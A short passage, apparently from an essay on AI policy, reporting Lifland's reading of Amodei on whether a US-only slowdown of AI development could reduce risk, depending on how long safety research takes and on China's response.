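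Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small. If a year or two of safety research is enough, the United States might be able to manage a slowdown alone. If the research takes ten years, an American slowdown is useful mainly for gaining time to reach an agreement, and its success depends on what China does with that time.
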